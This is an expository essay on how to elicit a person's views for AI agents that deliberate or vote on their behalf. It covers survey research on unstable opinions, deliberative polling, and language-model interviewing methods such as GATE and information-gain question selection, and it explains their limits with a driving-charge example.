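# Eliciting human perspectives for AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf

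## From a person's answers to an agent that speaks for them

An AI representative is an AI agent that speaks, ranks or votes for one person in a group discussion or decision. The agent usually runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To speak for someone, the agent needs her perspective, meaning her position on the issue and the reasons, values, priorities and experiences behind it. Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to express a perspective, such as a survey, an interview, a written statement or a vote.

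In an invented example, a woman lives in a city that plans to charge drivers £12 a day to enter the centre. She opposes the charge because of its cost to low-paid shift workers. The city wants to hear from residents before it settles the details, and it lets each of them send an AI agent to a discussion they have no time to attend.

### The four steps

The work starts with elicitation, in which the agent interviews the resident by text. She says she is against the charge. When the agent asks why, she describes the years she spent cleaning offices. The shift began at five, before the first bus, so everyone drove, and £12 is roughly what a cleaner earns in the first hour. When it asks what would change her mind, she says she could probably live with the charge if people on night and early shifts did not have to pay. She also mentions that the air outside her daughter's school is bad and that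 she has no better idea for cleaning it up. All of this is stated preference, which is what a person says she wants when asked, in whatever form the question allows. If the city had sent out a form with two boxes, her stated preference would have been a cross next to "oppose".

The system then stores the interview transcript, a summary, a memory file that the agent updates over time, a list of values, or a model trained on her answers. Any of these is called a stored representation, and from then on the agent works from it instead of from her.

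The agent then deliberates with the agents of other residents. In multi-agent deliberation, several AI agents exchange reasons and produce a joint text, a ranking or a decision. A joint text is a group statement if it expresses a position that all members of the group can endorse. The agents soon discuss matters that the interview didn't cover. For example, another agent may propose a monthly cap of £60, and the resident's agent has to infer her reaction from the stored representation. If that representation contains little relevant information, the language model can still produce a fluent answer, with no sign that it is a guess.

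Finally, the resident reads what the agent said in her name and corrects it. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform built around this loop, and its definition includes this last step: the person supplies her own input, the agent acts while she is away, and she can inspect and change what it said. Her corrections affect fidelity, which is how closely the agent's output matches what she would say or endorse. Making them also takes some of the time that the agent saves her. If the interview failed to bring out one of her reasons, that reason will be missing from the record and the discussion, and it will be added only if she notices the gap.

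### How deliberation differs from voting and bargaining

*Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues, 2018) defines deliberation as communication in which people weigh and reflect on preferences, values and interests that bear on a common concern. The definition is intentionally minimal, so that "bad deliberation" is not a contradiction.

A vote on the driving charge would count the resident as one "no", the same as a commuter who simply dislikes paying. In bargaining, the shopkeepers' association might drop its opposition in return for cheaper parking, and nobody would have to show that the deal is fair to anyone else. Cleaners on the five o'clock shift have little to trade and would probably get nothing. In a deliberation, the other participants owe the resident an answer to her objection, whatever her bargaining power. The chapter *What Deliberative Democracy Means* illustrates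 the difference with the decision to go to war, which no one seriously proposed to settle by logrolling (trading votes on one matter for votes on another) or by referendum.

Deliberation does not make voting unnecessary. Fearon (2012), in *Deliberation as Discussion*, asks what good reasons a group might have for talking before it decides. Bächtiger and colleagues answer in part that talk helps people understand the issue, their own interests and those of others. It can produce agreement, and where it does not, it clarifies what the vote is about. According to List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, normative theorists widely accept that democracy needs such discussion, while formal theorists have concentrated on how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Some AI systems join the two traditions. Their agents exchange opinions and draft texts, and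 a voting rule picks the winner.

Early accounts of deliberation centred on giving reasons, which critics took to mean the kind of argument one hears in a seminar. Later theorists, as Bächtiger and colleagues recount, widened the ideal to "relevant considerations", which include storytelling and testimony about one's own life. This change matters most for people with less formal education and others who are less comfortable with abstract argument. On this view, the resident's account of the five o'clock shift is itself a contribution to the discussion, so an agent that keeps only her conclusion loses part of what she had to say.

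### Why hand the work to agents

The usual argument begins with scarce attention. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) report in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that citizens' assemblies, in which a sample of the public studies an issue and makes recommendations, typically have 50 to 200 members, and that even well-funded deliberative polls have at most a few hundred. Town halls are open to everyone in principle, but they favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill. Enríquez and colleagues list working parents, non-native speakers and shift workers among those shut out. In the driving-charge example, the people who would pay most are therefore among the least likely to come to the hearing.

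Proposals for software to participate in a person's place go back at least to 2005. In *Augmented Democracy*, César Hidalgo suggested giving each citizen a "digital twin", a personal agent that predicts how they would vote on a bill and learns from their corrections. He cited low participation on voting platforms in Madrid and Chile as evidence that people lack time and "cognitive bandwidth" rather than ways to participate. He called only for unofficial, non-binding trials.

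*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons besides the number of discussions a person could join. Some topics are so technical that people would need training to take part. Other decisions depend on information that a company or government cannot readily share with the public but might let an agent use. Both reasons are plausible, but neither has much evidence behind it yet. The paper's experiment with human participants included no topic of either kind. Confidentiality also weakens the fourth step. If the resident's agent changed its position because of a document she may not read, she could see the change but not judge whether it was justified.

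Enríquez and colleagues start from the same shortage of attention but draw the opposite conclusion. They want AI to make deliberation easier for people by prompting them to reflect, summarising thousands of comments and moderating exchanges, but not to reach judgements for them. They argue that the benefits of deliberation, such as changed preferences, greater empathy and mutual justification, require people to take part themselves. The disagreement is about what deliberation is for. If its purpose is a decision that takes everyone's reasons into account, an agent that presents the resident's reasons achieves a good part of it. But if deliberation is also meant to change the people who take part, she gets little from a discussion she did not hear.

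The same difficulty affects what the agent should say. A considered view is one a person holds after getting relevant information, hearing opposing reasons and having time to reflect. Suppose another agent shows that the charge would pay for a night bus. The resident's agent can go on reporting what she said in the interview, but that ignores the new fact. Or it can estimate what she would think after hearing about the bus, but that attributes to her a change of mind she has not had. Low and colleagues acknowledge that in delegated deliberation the agents take over most of the stage at which people would normally revise their preferences. They leave open whether the people represented also change their minds, perhaps after reading the result.

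### Mediator, representative and persona

AI can play three roles in a deliberation, and the same language model can fill any of them if given different instructions. One is the mediator, which works between people who are present. The Habermas Machine, for instance, drafts group statements from participants' written opinions and revises them in response to their critiques. Because participants are present, they can object if the mediator summarises their views badly. This role is limited, as Low and colleagues point out, because participants must still read, write and return as the discussion moves on.

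Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, describe representation as making an absent individual's preferences present through a proxy. They ask that the proxy be faithful to the individual, which is stricter than asking it to resemble her group. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) relates the role to proxy voting, in which a voter hands her rights to someone else. That voter chooses among people who already have their own views, whereas the designer of an AI representative tries to fit the agent to one voter. The person represented can object to what the agent says only afterwards, and only if the system shows her.

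A persona is a description of an invented or typical person that a model plays. No real person is being represented who could correct the answers, so the only available check is to compare many personas with many real people. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, made that comparison in South Korea. They gave 640 personas demographic details and a short narrative, but no opinions, and asked them eight policy questions from two national surveys. Across demographic groups, the personas' answers differed from the survey respondents' by an average of 29 percentage points. Where one group in the surveys favoured a position more than another, the personas reproduced the direction of the difference in 49 of 110 comparisons, which is no better than chance.

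The personas were also too similar to each other. On the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, while two real respondents matched on these traits did so 4 to 8% of the time. A persona with the resident's demographic profile therefore could not stand in for her, since she and a neighbour with the same profile may well disagree about the charge. Jang and colleagues think simulated discussions can help surface arguments. A persona might raise the problem of the five o'clock shift when no one else has thought of it, but this would not reliably show how many people share the objection.

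These roles are easy to confuse because transcripts of agents talking look much the same whoever the agents stand for. Some studies also mix the roles. In experiments by Anthis and colleagues, some agents spoke for real participants, others played invented people, and a separate "Policy Writer" agent drafted the joint text. Findings about how agents behave when playing invented people in such a setting may not hold for agents that represent real ones.

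### One view, stored in four ways

The driving charge shows how much depends on the second step. Suppose another agent proposes during the discussion to exempt anyone whose shift starts before six.

If the system stored only the word "oppose", the resident's agent has no basis for a reply, because it cannot detect that the proposal answers her main objection. A language model can still easily generate reasons against a driving charge, so the agent may cite lost trade in the shops or government overreach, though she gave neither reason and might reject both.

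A rating on a scale from 1 to 5 adds some information about how strong an opinion is. She might choose 2, "somewhat oppose", because she firmly objects to one effect of the charge but sympathizes with its aim. A shopkeeper who is mildly annoyed by the whole plan would also choose 2. With the exemption in place, her rating might rise to 4 while his stayed the same, and an agent couldn't predict that difference from the two original ratings.

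A paragraph works much better. It might read: "She opposes the charge because it would hit low-paid shift workers who have no public transport at the hours when they travel. She would support it with an exemption for them." The agent can then welcome the proposal and say why. But the human or model that wrote the summary has changed "could probably live with" to "would support" and left out the school. If the discussion then moves towards scrapping the charge altogether, the resident might hesitate, but the agent would have no reason to do so from this paragraph.

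The transcript keeps the hedge, the school and the years of cleaning. It also keeps the interviewer's questions, so readers can see which points she raised herself and which ones the agent put to her. But it contains nothing on subjects the interview didn't cover, such as whether carers who drive between clients should pay. The agent must also interpret the transcript again each time it speaks, and it may give too much weight to a passing remark. The full transcript also includes details she may not want to bring into a discussion with strangers, such as her daughter's school.

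To judge such a system, readers need to know what it asked the person, what it kept from her answers, and how researchers checked the agent's fidelity to her views. A form with two boxes and an hour's conversation can draw very different material from the same person. Even a good interview makes little difference if the agent later works from one line of it. Researchers can check fidelity by comparing the agent's answers with the person's own, asking her whether she endorses what it said, or having another model judge, and these checks may disagree. Comparing answers also requires a baseline, because people often answer the same question differently a few weeks later. Test-retest agreement measures how often they give the same answer twice. An agent that matches a person's answers about as often as she matches her own is doing as well as this check can show.

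## Whether people have a settled view to elicit

Since the 1950s, survey researchers have asked people the same questions more than once and compared their answers. The answers were inconsistent enough to start a long dispute about whether most people hold views on public policy at all. Anyone who wants to speak for another person faces the same question. If someone gives different answers a month apart, the interviewer may have misunderstood one of them, or the person may have changed their mind or had no view until asked.

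### Three interviews in four years

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan interviewed the same sample of American adults and asked them the same questions about government policy, on subjects such as school desegregation, foreign aid, job guarantees and the role of private business in housing and electric power. The political scientist Philip Converse analysed the answers in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

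Converse's two-year correlations were also low, at 0.3 to 0.5 according to *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981). A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else between the two interviews, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the first answers did not help predict the second. Loyalty to a political party was far steadier over the same period, so the respondents were not simply careless.

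Converse had two reasons to think that the changes in people's answers over two years were not real changes of opinion. First, the totals on each side barely moved, so almost everyone who switched sides would have had to be offset by someone switching the other way. Second, the answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as the answers from 1958 did. If opinions had been drifting, the 1956 answers should have been worse predictors because they were two years older.

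Converse proposed instead that on any one issue some people have a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. Suppose 6 people in 20 have a fixed opinion. Those 6 give the same answer both times, and about 7 of the other 14 do so by chance, for a total of 13, which is what Converse observed. The time between interviews makes no difference, because a random answer given in 1956 doesn't help predict the same person's answer in either 1958 or 1960.

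If this "black-and-white" model is right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so the switchers' 1958 answers should be unrelated to their 1960 answers. Converse checked this. The model fitted almost perfectly on the question about private business in housing and power, which he had picked because it was abstract and remote from most people's lives. It fitted less well on the other questions, which he put down to a small number of people who had really changed their minds. Researchers came to call the random answers "non-attitudes". Smith notes that in the extreme case, up to 80% of the public had no real position on the question.

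Converse, who had done some interviewing himself, recalled respondents who hinted or openly admitted that they were answering questions they had no opinion on out of courtesy, or to avoid looking ignorant. Smith collects stronger evidence. In 1978 the General Social Survey, a large American survey, asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the interviewer did not mention "don't know" as a possible answer, 4.7% gave it, and when the interviewer offered it, 22.4% did. In an earlier study in Illinois, between 14% and 47% of people who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it. Surveys therefore hide a good deal of ignorance, but the answers may not be random, since a person who cannot define a tariff may have long disliked foreign competition.

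### Noise in the question or in the person

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed Converse's data and attributed nearly all the inconsistency in the answers to vague wording and vague response categories. On this view, people do have definite opinions, but someone whose opinion lies halfway between "agree" and "strongly agree" may pick one in 1956 and the other in 1958 without changing their opinion.

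If so, researchers can correct for the noise. They treat each answer as the sum of a true opinion and a random error, and they define reliability as the share of the variation in answers that comes from the true opinions. If the errors in the two interviews are unrelated and the reliability is the same both times, then

observed correlation = true stability × reliability.

If people's answers have an observed correlation of 0.4 over time and a reliability of 0.5, this implies that the true stability of their opinions is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Answers that look almost random can therefore come from people whose opinions hardly change.

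The interpretation depends on the reliability, which nobody can observe directly but which a third interview helps to estimate. If reliability were 0.5, true stability were 0.8 over each two-year gap, and the changes in the two gaps were unrelated, then true stability over four years would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The observed correlation would fall from 0.4 over two years to 0.32 over four. But Converse found that four-year correlations were about as high as two-year ones. If both are 0.4 and the changes are again unrelated, reliability must be 0.4 and true stability must be 1. Converse could explain the equal correlations with 40% of people holding a fixed opinion and 60% guessing, but they fit just as well if everyone has a fixed opinion and 60% of the variation in answers is noise.

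The correlations alone cannot settle the matter, so researchers looked at who gives unstable answers. Well-informed people should change their answers less than others if the cause is missing opinions, but about as much if the cause is bad questions. Converse thought the cause was missing opinions. He estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same position two years later, but Smith considers this weak evidence because Converse had not interviewed American politicians repeatedly and their questions often differed from the public's. Converse's better evidence was that ordinary respondents who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave answers on it that were nearly as stable as party loyalty. *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* (1991) also reports that older respondents and those with less schooling gave the least reliable answers.

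Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) revived Achen's side of the argument by averaging answers to many questions on related policies, so that random errors cancel out. In the example above, averaging four questions that measure the same opinion should raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the observed correlation from 0.4 to 0.64. *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney 2019) found a similar rise in an American panel from 1972 and 1976, where the average correlation was 0.43 for single economic questions and 0.61 for the average of four. Ansolabehere and colleagues took such results to mean that most people do hold stable opinions, at least in broad areas such as economic policy.

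Freeder and colleagues object that averaging removes random noise whatever its source, whether people misread the question or their opinions waver. Averaging also has a practical limit. Someone's average across economic questions shows roughly where she stands on economic policy, but anyone speaking for her about a particular charge needs to know what she thinks of that charge.

Freeder and colleagues tested a narrower kind of knowledge than earlier studies had. They checked whether respondents knew which presidential candidate was further left on each of the four economic questions. Among people who got all four right in both years, the correlation between their 1972 and 1976 scores was 0.88. Among people who got none right, it was 0.36, even after averaging. General political knowledge made much less difference. The correlation was 0.57 for the least knowledgeable fifth and 0.67 for the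 most knowledgeable fifth. From similar comparisons in other American and British panels, Freeder and colleagues concluded that only about 20 to 40% of US citizens hold stable views on many policy issues.

This is the best evidence that much of the instability lies in the opinions themselves. But the stable respondents were mostly people who also agreed with their party, and some of them may only have been repeating a position they had learned from it, so a stable answer doesn't show that someone has thought about the issue. Freeder and colleagues leave open whether caring about an issue leads people to learn the parties' positions or learning the positions leads them to care.

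### Whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, described the debate as one between "vague minds" and "vague questions" and thought both sides had missed something. They started from long interviews about equality by the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild. One of her subjects, Vincent Sartori, could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He believed that most rich people did not deserve their wealth, but was also angry at "welfare cheats". He had plenty of opinions, and a clearer question would not have helped him decide.

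In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) model how people answer survey questions. They call any reason for favouring one side of an issue a consideration, and they make three assumptions. Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues. People answer a question by averaging the considerations on their minds at that moment. Which considerations come to mind depends partly on chance, but people are more likely to think of those they have used recently.

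A hypothetical example shows how this produces unstable answers. A man has six equally weighty considerations about a driving charge, four against it and two in favour, and they stay the same across two interviews. If he answers quickly, based on one consideration picked at random, he opposes the charge two times out of three, so the chance that he takes the same side in both interviews is 4/9 + 1/9, or 56%. If he thinks longer, recalls three considerations at random and sides with the majority of them, he opposes the charge 80% of the time and takes the same side in both interviews 68% of the time.

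Zaller and Feldman looked for such considerations in a national survey of 457 people in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. Half the respondents answered a policy question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half said what the question's key phrases brought to mind before answering it. On each of the three issues, about three quarters of this second group showed some sign of conflict over the two interviews. In May, one teacher emphatically wanted more government services because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

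Converse would have to say that this teacher had no opinion, and Achen that one of the answers was an error. Neither seems right, because the teacher gave a sensible reason each time. However, the evidence for Zaller and Feldman's model is indirect. Coders disagreed on 10 to 15% of cases and could not always tell whether two remarks were separate reasons or one reason stated twice. People who explain an answer they have just given may also be defending it rather than reporting how they reached it. Zaller and Feldman accept that the match between people's remarks and their answers does not prove that the considerations caused the answers.

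### Preferences made during the asking

The sampling model still assumes that the considerations exist before anyone asks. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic went further and argued that people often construct their preferences while they are being asked about them. His main evidence is that two equivalent ways of asking can produce opposite answers.

In a typical experiment, one bet gives an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4 and another gives a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40. When asked which bet they would rather play, most people choose the $4 bet. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, most put a higher price on the $40 bet. A common explanation is that people start from the size of the prize when naming a price but pay more attention to the odds when choosing. Random error cannot account for the reversal, since it goes mostly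 in one direction and recurs when others repeat the experiment. If a person ranks two options one way when choosing and the other way when pricing, it is hard to say what her preference was before either question.

Slovic's "often" matters because some preferences are settled before anyone asks about them. Someone who has drunk her coffee black for 20 years does not make up that preference when a waiter asks. His claim is most convincing for choices that are unfamiliar or involve awkward trade-offs, as many policy questions do.

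Longer interviews do not solve the problem, because talking can change what a person thinks, either by unsettling a view or by helping to form one. Zaller and Feldman acknowledge in their earlier paper that Hochschild's probing may have created ambivalence in people who had felt none. But they also report that answers in their own 1987 survey were unusually stable, and suggest that this was partly because respondents had to discuss their ideas.

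### How wording and order matter

In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, interviewers asked half of a sample of Americans whether communist reporters should be allowed into the United States, and 37% were willing to let them in. Interviewers first asked the other half whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured. In that half, 73% were then willing to admit the communist reporters.

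If Converse was right, people with no opinion took the first question as a hint, and people with a real opinion should have ignored it. Zaller and Feldman cite research in which effects of this kind appeared among all types of respondents, which is evidence against his view. Achen blames the wording, but his correction deals only with random error. Suppose an interviewer asks the same slanted question twice. Everybody's answer shifts the same way both times, so the two sets of answers agree well and the correction does not detect the bias. High test-retest agreement therefore cannot rule out a leading question.

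The sampling model explains the result more naturally. The question about American reporters brings fairness to mind, and people who care about fairness also apply it to the other side. On Slovic's view, there may be no neutral order to compare with, because people build their answers partly from the order in which the questions come. The same would be true of the order of options within a question. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) describe "response-order effects", in which changing only the order of the options changes people's answers.

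Such effects are common but do not always occur. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, varied how questions framed an issue and found that support shifted in two of the four areas he tested. He later conceded that his theory had overlooked some attitudes that are harder to shape. Converse's respondents who raised a subject without prompting may hold such attitudes, and an interviewer who asks them about that subject has a good chance of finding a view they already held.

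### What makes a view considered

If quick answers depend on whatever comes to mind, one remedy is to give people a chance to form a considered view before asking them. The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polling for this purpose. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, bring the participants together to discuss the issues, and then ask the same questions again. The second set of answers is supposed to show what the public would think if it could consider the issues under good conditions.

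America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters from around the country to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019. They received briefing materials that advisers from both parties had checked, talked in moderated small groups, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. The topics were immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group stayed home and answered the questionnaire before and after the weekend, so the researchers could separate the effect of the event from that of the week's news.

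Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and Bradburn report the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). Opinions changed a lot, and the two parties moved closer together on most of the proposals that had sharply divided them. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to live in the country legally fell from about 80% to about 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from about 60% to about 20%.

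The sampling model gives some reason to treat the second answers as what these people really thought, since the man with six considerations is more likely to follow the overall balance of his reasons when he thinks of three of them than when he thinks of one. But the weekend also gave people new considerations, which someone else chose, and different but equally fair briefing materials might have led them to different answers.

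People's views after deliberation also depend on whom they deliberate with. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss three issues with others from their own town. The groups mostly became more extreme. Fishkin's groups, which were mixed and had moderators, produced the opposite result. Anyone who thinks their conclusions are truer has to explain why people should deliberate in mixed groups. A good answer is that people in mixed groups have to deal with objections they would otherwise not hear, but this is an argument about how people ought to form opinions and doesn't show what they already thought. Some of Fishkin's participants may also have moderated their answers because they had spent three pleasant days with people who disagreed with them.

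Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found that participants and the control group voted differently a year later, and attribute the difference to greater political engagement. The new opinions may still not have lasted, because people can become more engaged and return to their old view of immigration.

Calling a view "considered" describes how a person reached it. The view may still be wrong, and she might have reached a different one after a different weekend of deliberation. There is more reason to base a decision on a considered view than on a hasty one because the considered view has held up against more objections.

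### Three accounts of what elicitation does

These disputes leave three ways to understand what happens when someone elicits a perspective, and the three lead to different conclusions about the resident from the driving-charge example. Suppose she tells an interviewer in May that she could probably live with the charge if shift workers were exempt, but in June says she opposes it even with an exemption.

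On the discovery account, she already has a view and the interviewer's job is to find it. Any gap between that view and the record is an error, whether it comes from a vague question, a leading one or a misheard answer. If the two records differ, at least one is wrong unless she changed her mind in between. The remedy is to ask again in several ways and work out which answer is wrong. This is Achen's account, and it makes test-retest agreement a natural measure of quality.

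On the construction account, the interviewer helps her to form a view. She may have had no earlier view for the record to match, so a difference between her May and June answers does not show that either interview failed. An interview goes wrong when it forms her view badly. Perhaps the interviewer in May pressed her towards a compromise, or perhaps nobody in June reminded her of the air outside her daughter's school, which she would have wanted to consider. Two careful interviews might still produce different views, and this account gives no basis for choosing between them.

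On the endorsement account, elicitation succeeds when it produces a statement that she accepts as hers, even if the thought is new to her and the words are someone else's. It fails if it attributes to her something she would reject on reading it, even if she said it word for word in May. It also fails if it counts her approval when she barely read the text or did not see what it committed her to. Here the interviewer would show her both answers and ask which one she wants to stand by. The weakness of this account is that people may approve a well-written paragraph that states a firmer view than they hold, much as survey respondents pick an option to be polite.

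An interviewee may have settled answers to some questions and not to others. She remembers the five o'clock shift whether or not anyone asks about it, so an interviewer who writes down the wrong hour has made a mistake. But she may have no opinion of a £60 monthly cap until someone explains it to her, and any opinion she then forms will partly reflect that explanation.

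## Letting a language model ask the questions

If people form some of their opinions while answering questions, it matters who asks the questions and how they choose them. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model choose and ask the questions, then use the transcript to predict the person's judgement on cases that hadn't come up. They call this method Generative Active Task Elicitation (GATE).

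Interviews by a language model are meant to give people a better way to tell software what they want. People have mostly done this by writing a prompt or labelling examples. A prompt can contain anything, but its author has to foresee every awkward case alone and in one go. Labelling can adapt, since a program can choose each new example based on the previous labels, but the person can only give labels. An interview can adapt and also lets people answer in their own words.

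### Five minutes about a loaf of bread

In the moral part of the experiment, GPT-4 tried to find out when, if ever, a participant thought it ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Some participants got yes-or-no questions, such as whether it would be ethical to steal the bread for a starving child. Others got open questions, such as how hunger or poverty affects the ethics of the theft. A third group judged cases that the model invented, including one in which someone steals from a large company to feed their family. One participant had no problem with that theft but would have objected if the motive had been to get back at the company, a distinction that a bare "yes" would not have recorded.

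The other two domains were online articles people might want to read and strings of text that might look like an email address. In all, 388 people took part, with 19 to 31 for each method in each domain. The interviews lasted five minutes. For comparison, other participants spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences. In the article domain, two more groups labelled real headlines. The software picked these at random for one group and to cover many topics for the other. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from what each person had said or written.

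For each new case, the model gave a probability that the person would say yes. A prediction of 0.8 scored 0.8 if she said yes and 0.2 if she said no. Li and colleagues then subtracted the score GPT-4 got with no information about her. They also recalculated this gain for every minute of the interview and took the area under the resulting curve, which favours methods that learn quickly.

With the articles and the bread, answers to all three kinds of question predicted people's judgements significantly better than predictions made knowing nothing about the person. With the email addresses, only answers about the invented cases did. The interviews beat the written paragraph less consistently, in 6 of 10 comparisons of the final score and in 7 of 10 that took speed into account. They had no significant advantage over it in the moral domain, but with about 30 people per method, the experiment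 could easily have missed a moderate one.

The best argument for asking questions may be that people who wrote paragraphs tended to think they had covered their preferences well until they saw the test cases. Their average rating of their own coverage, on a scale from 1 to 7, then fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for the bread. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". He may have described his rule badly or had no view on ".edu" until he saw it.

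Participants could look back at what they had said while they judged the test cases, which could have made every method look better than it was. Li and colleagues told them to ignore their earlier statements if their intuition differed, but could not check whether they did. Some of the agreement may come from people trying to be consistent with what they had said five minutes earlier.

### Choosing the next question

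GATE's prompt simply told GPT-4 to come up with the most informative question it could. There is a more exact way to choose, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. The interviewer starts with a list of reasons a person might have and a probability p for each. Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain the interviewer is:

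H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all the reasons on the list. Two equally likely reasons give an entropy of 1 bit, and a single certain reason gives 0. The expected information gain of a question is the amount by which it should reduce the entropy, averaged over the answers the person might give:

expected information gain = H(before asking) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Suppose the interviewer knows that a resident opposes the driving charge but not why, and assigns a 50% probability each to cost and government overreach. The entropy is 1 bit. A resident with either reason would answer no to "Do you support it?", so asking that question leaves the probabilities unchanged and the information gain is 0 bits.

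"Would you support it with a rebate for low earners?" works better. If someone who objects to the cost would answer yes with probability 0.9, and someone who objects to overreach would do so with probability 0.2, the overall chance of a yes is 0.55. A yes raises the probability that the objection is cost to 0.45 / 0.55 = 82% and leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty. A no raises the probability that it is overreach to 0.40 / 0.45 = 89% and leaves 0.50 bits. On average, 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.60 bits remain, so the question provides about 0.40 bits of information.

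A question can be useless even when its answer is hard to predict. If half the people in each group cycle to work, the interviewer can't guess whether this resident does, but finding out wouldn't help it tell whether the resident's concern is cost or overreach. For this reason, *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) distinguishes information gain from "uncertainty sampling", which picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. *VISTA* (2026) describes a further refinement, in which the software scores a question by how much it should improve predictions of the particular answers it needs. If the city only wants to know how residents would vote on an exemption for early shifts, the interviewer can skip questions about reasons that don't affect that vote.

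Methods of this kind have done better than simply asking a model for a good question. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) reports substantial gains in 20 Questions and in working out a user's preferences. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang and Zollo (2025) trained a model to simulate answers a person has not given yet, and used it to pick questions. Their method beat the alternatives in 20 Questions, opinion polling and student assessment.

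In 20 Questions, though, the answer is fixed before the first question, so it is an easy case for any method that assumes there is something to discover. Simulated users raise a similar problem. *TO-GATE* (2025), which presents a trained successor to GATE, used data generated by GPT-4 for its experiments and acknowledges that real people may respond differently. Li and colleagues had already compared simulated users with real ones and found that the simulations were a fair guide to which methods worked best for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgements.

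### What the formula leaves out

The calculation covers only the reasons on the list. A resident who thinks the council will waste the money would probably say no to the rebate, and the interviewer would become 89% sure that she objects to government overreach. The interviewer would next ask another question to separate cost from overreach, so she might never get to correct the mistake. An open question at the start would help, because she could name a reason not on the list.

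The result also depends on the probability of each answer, which Choudhury and colleagues derive from the language model's predictions. If the true chances of a yes to the rebate were 0.6 and 0.5 instead of 0.9 and 0.2, the question would yield less than 0.01 bits. The South Korean personas matched real survey respondents poorly, which is a reason to doubt a model's predictions about what different kinds of people think.

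The formula doesn't account for fatigue, so an interviewer that follows it will keep asking as long as there is anything left to learn. *VISTA* partly addresses this by ending the interview when the best remaining question is worth less than a set fraction of the best first question, but someone may be tired well before that point. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), people who took a shorter survey rated the AI interviewer more favourably than those who took a longer one, although the technology was the same.

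The formula's most serious omission is that people may make up an answer on the spot. It treats a yes to the rebate as evidence of a reason the resident already had. If she had never thought about rebates and said yes because the idea sounded fair, the formula would still credit the question with 0.40 bits. One safeguard is to show people what the software has concluded. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes an experiment on moral dilemmas with 450 participants. In one condition, the model put its three main inferences about a person into words, and the person kept or removed each one. The resident could catch a wrong inference this way, but she may well keep one based on an answer she has just made up and still likes.

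### When adaptive questions made no difference

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested adaptive questions on real people and found no benefit. A language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour. It asked ten open questions about different areas of psychology, then three to five more based on the person's answers. The participants then decided what to do in 25 dilemmas. Afterwards, 26 of them answered four fixed follow-up questions.

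GPT-5 tried to predict each person's decisions from their transcript. For the 26 people who answered both kinds of follow-up, it was right 40.2% of the time with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones. With the full interviews, it was right 40.0% of the time across all 46 people. It scored 39.2% when it knew nothing about the person, and guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7%. The confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than about three points from the interviews.

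To find out why, Su and colleagues had a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, search the transcripts for evidence that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. It found none for 85% of the wrong predictions it examined. The interviews did contain other information. With them, GPT-5 could name the Myers-Briggs personality type of 54% of people in two guesses, up from 33% without them.

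The difference from GATE probably comes from the interview topics. GATE's questions and test cases were both about stealing bread, while this interview covered a person's life in general and the dilemmas could be about anything. An hour of questions about the resident's character might show that she is conscientious and warm without showing what she would accept in return for a driving charge. An interviewer that has to represent her on the charge should therefore ask her about it.

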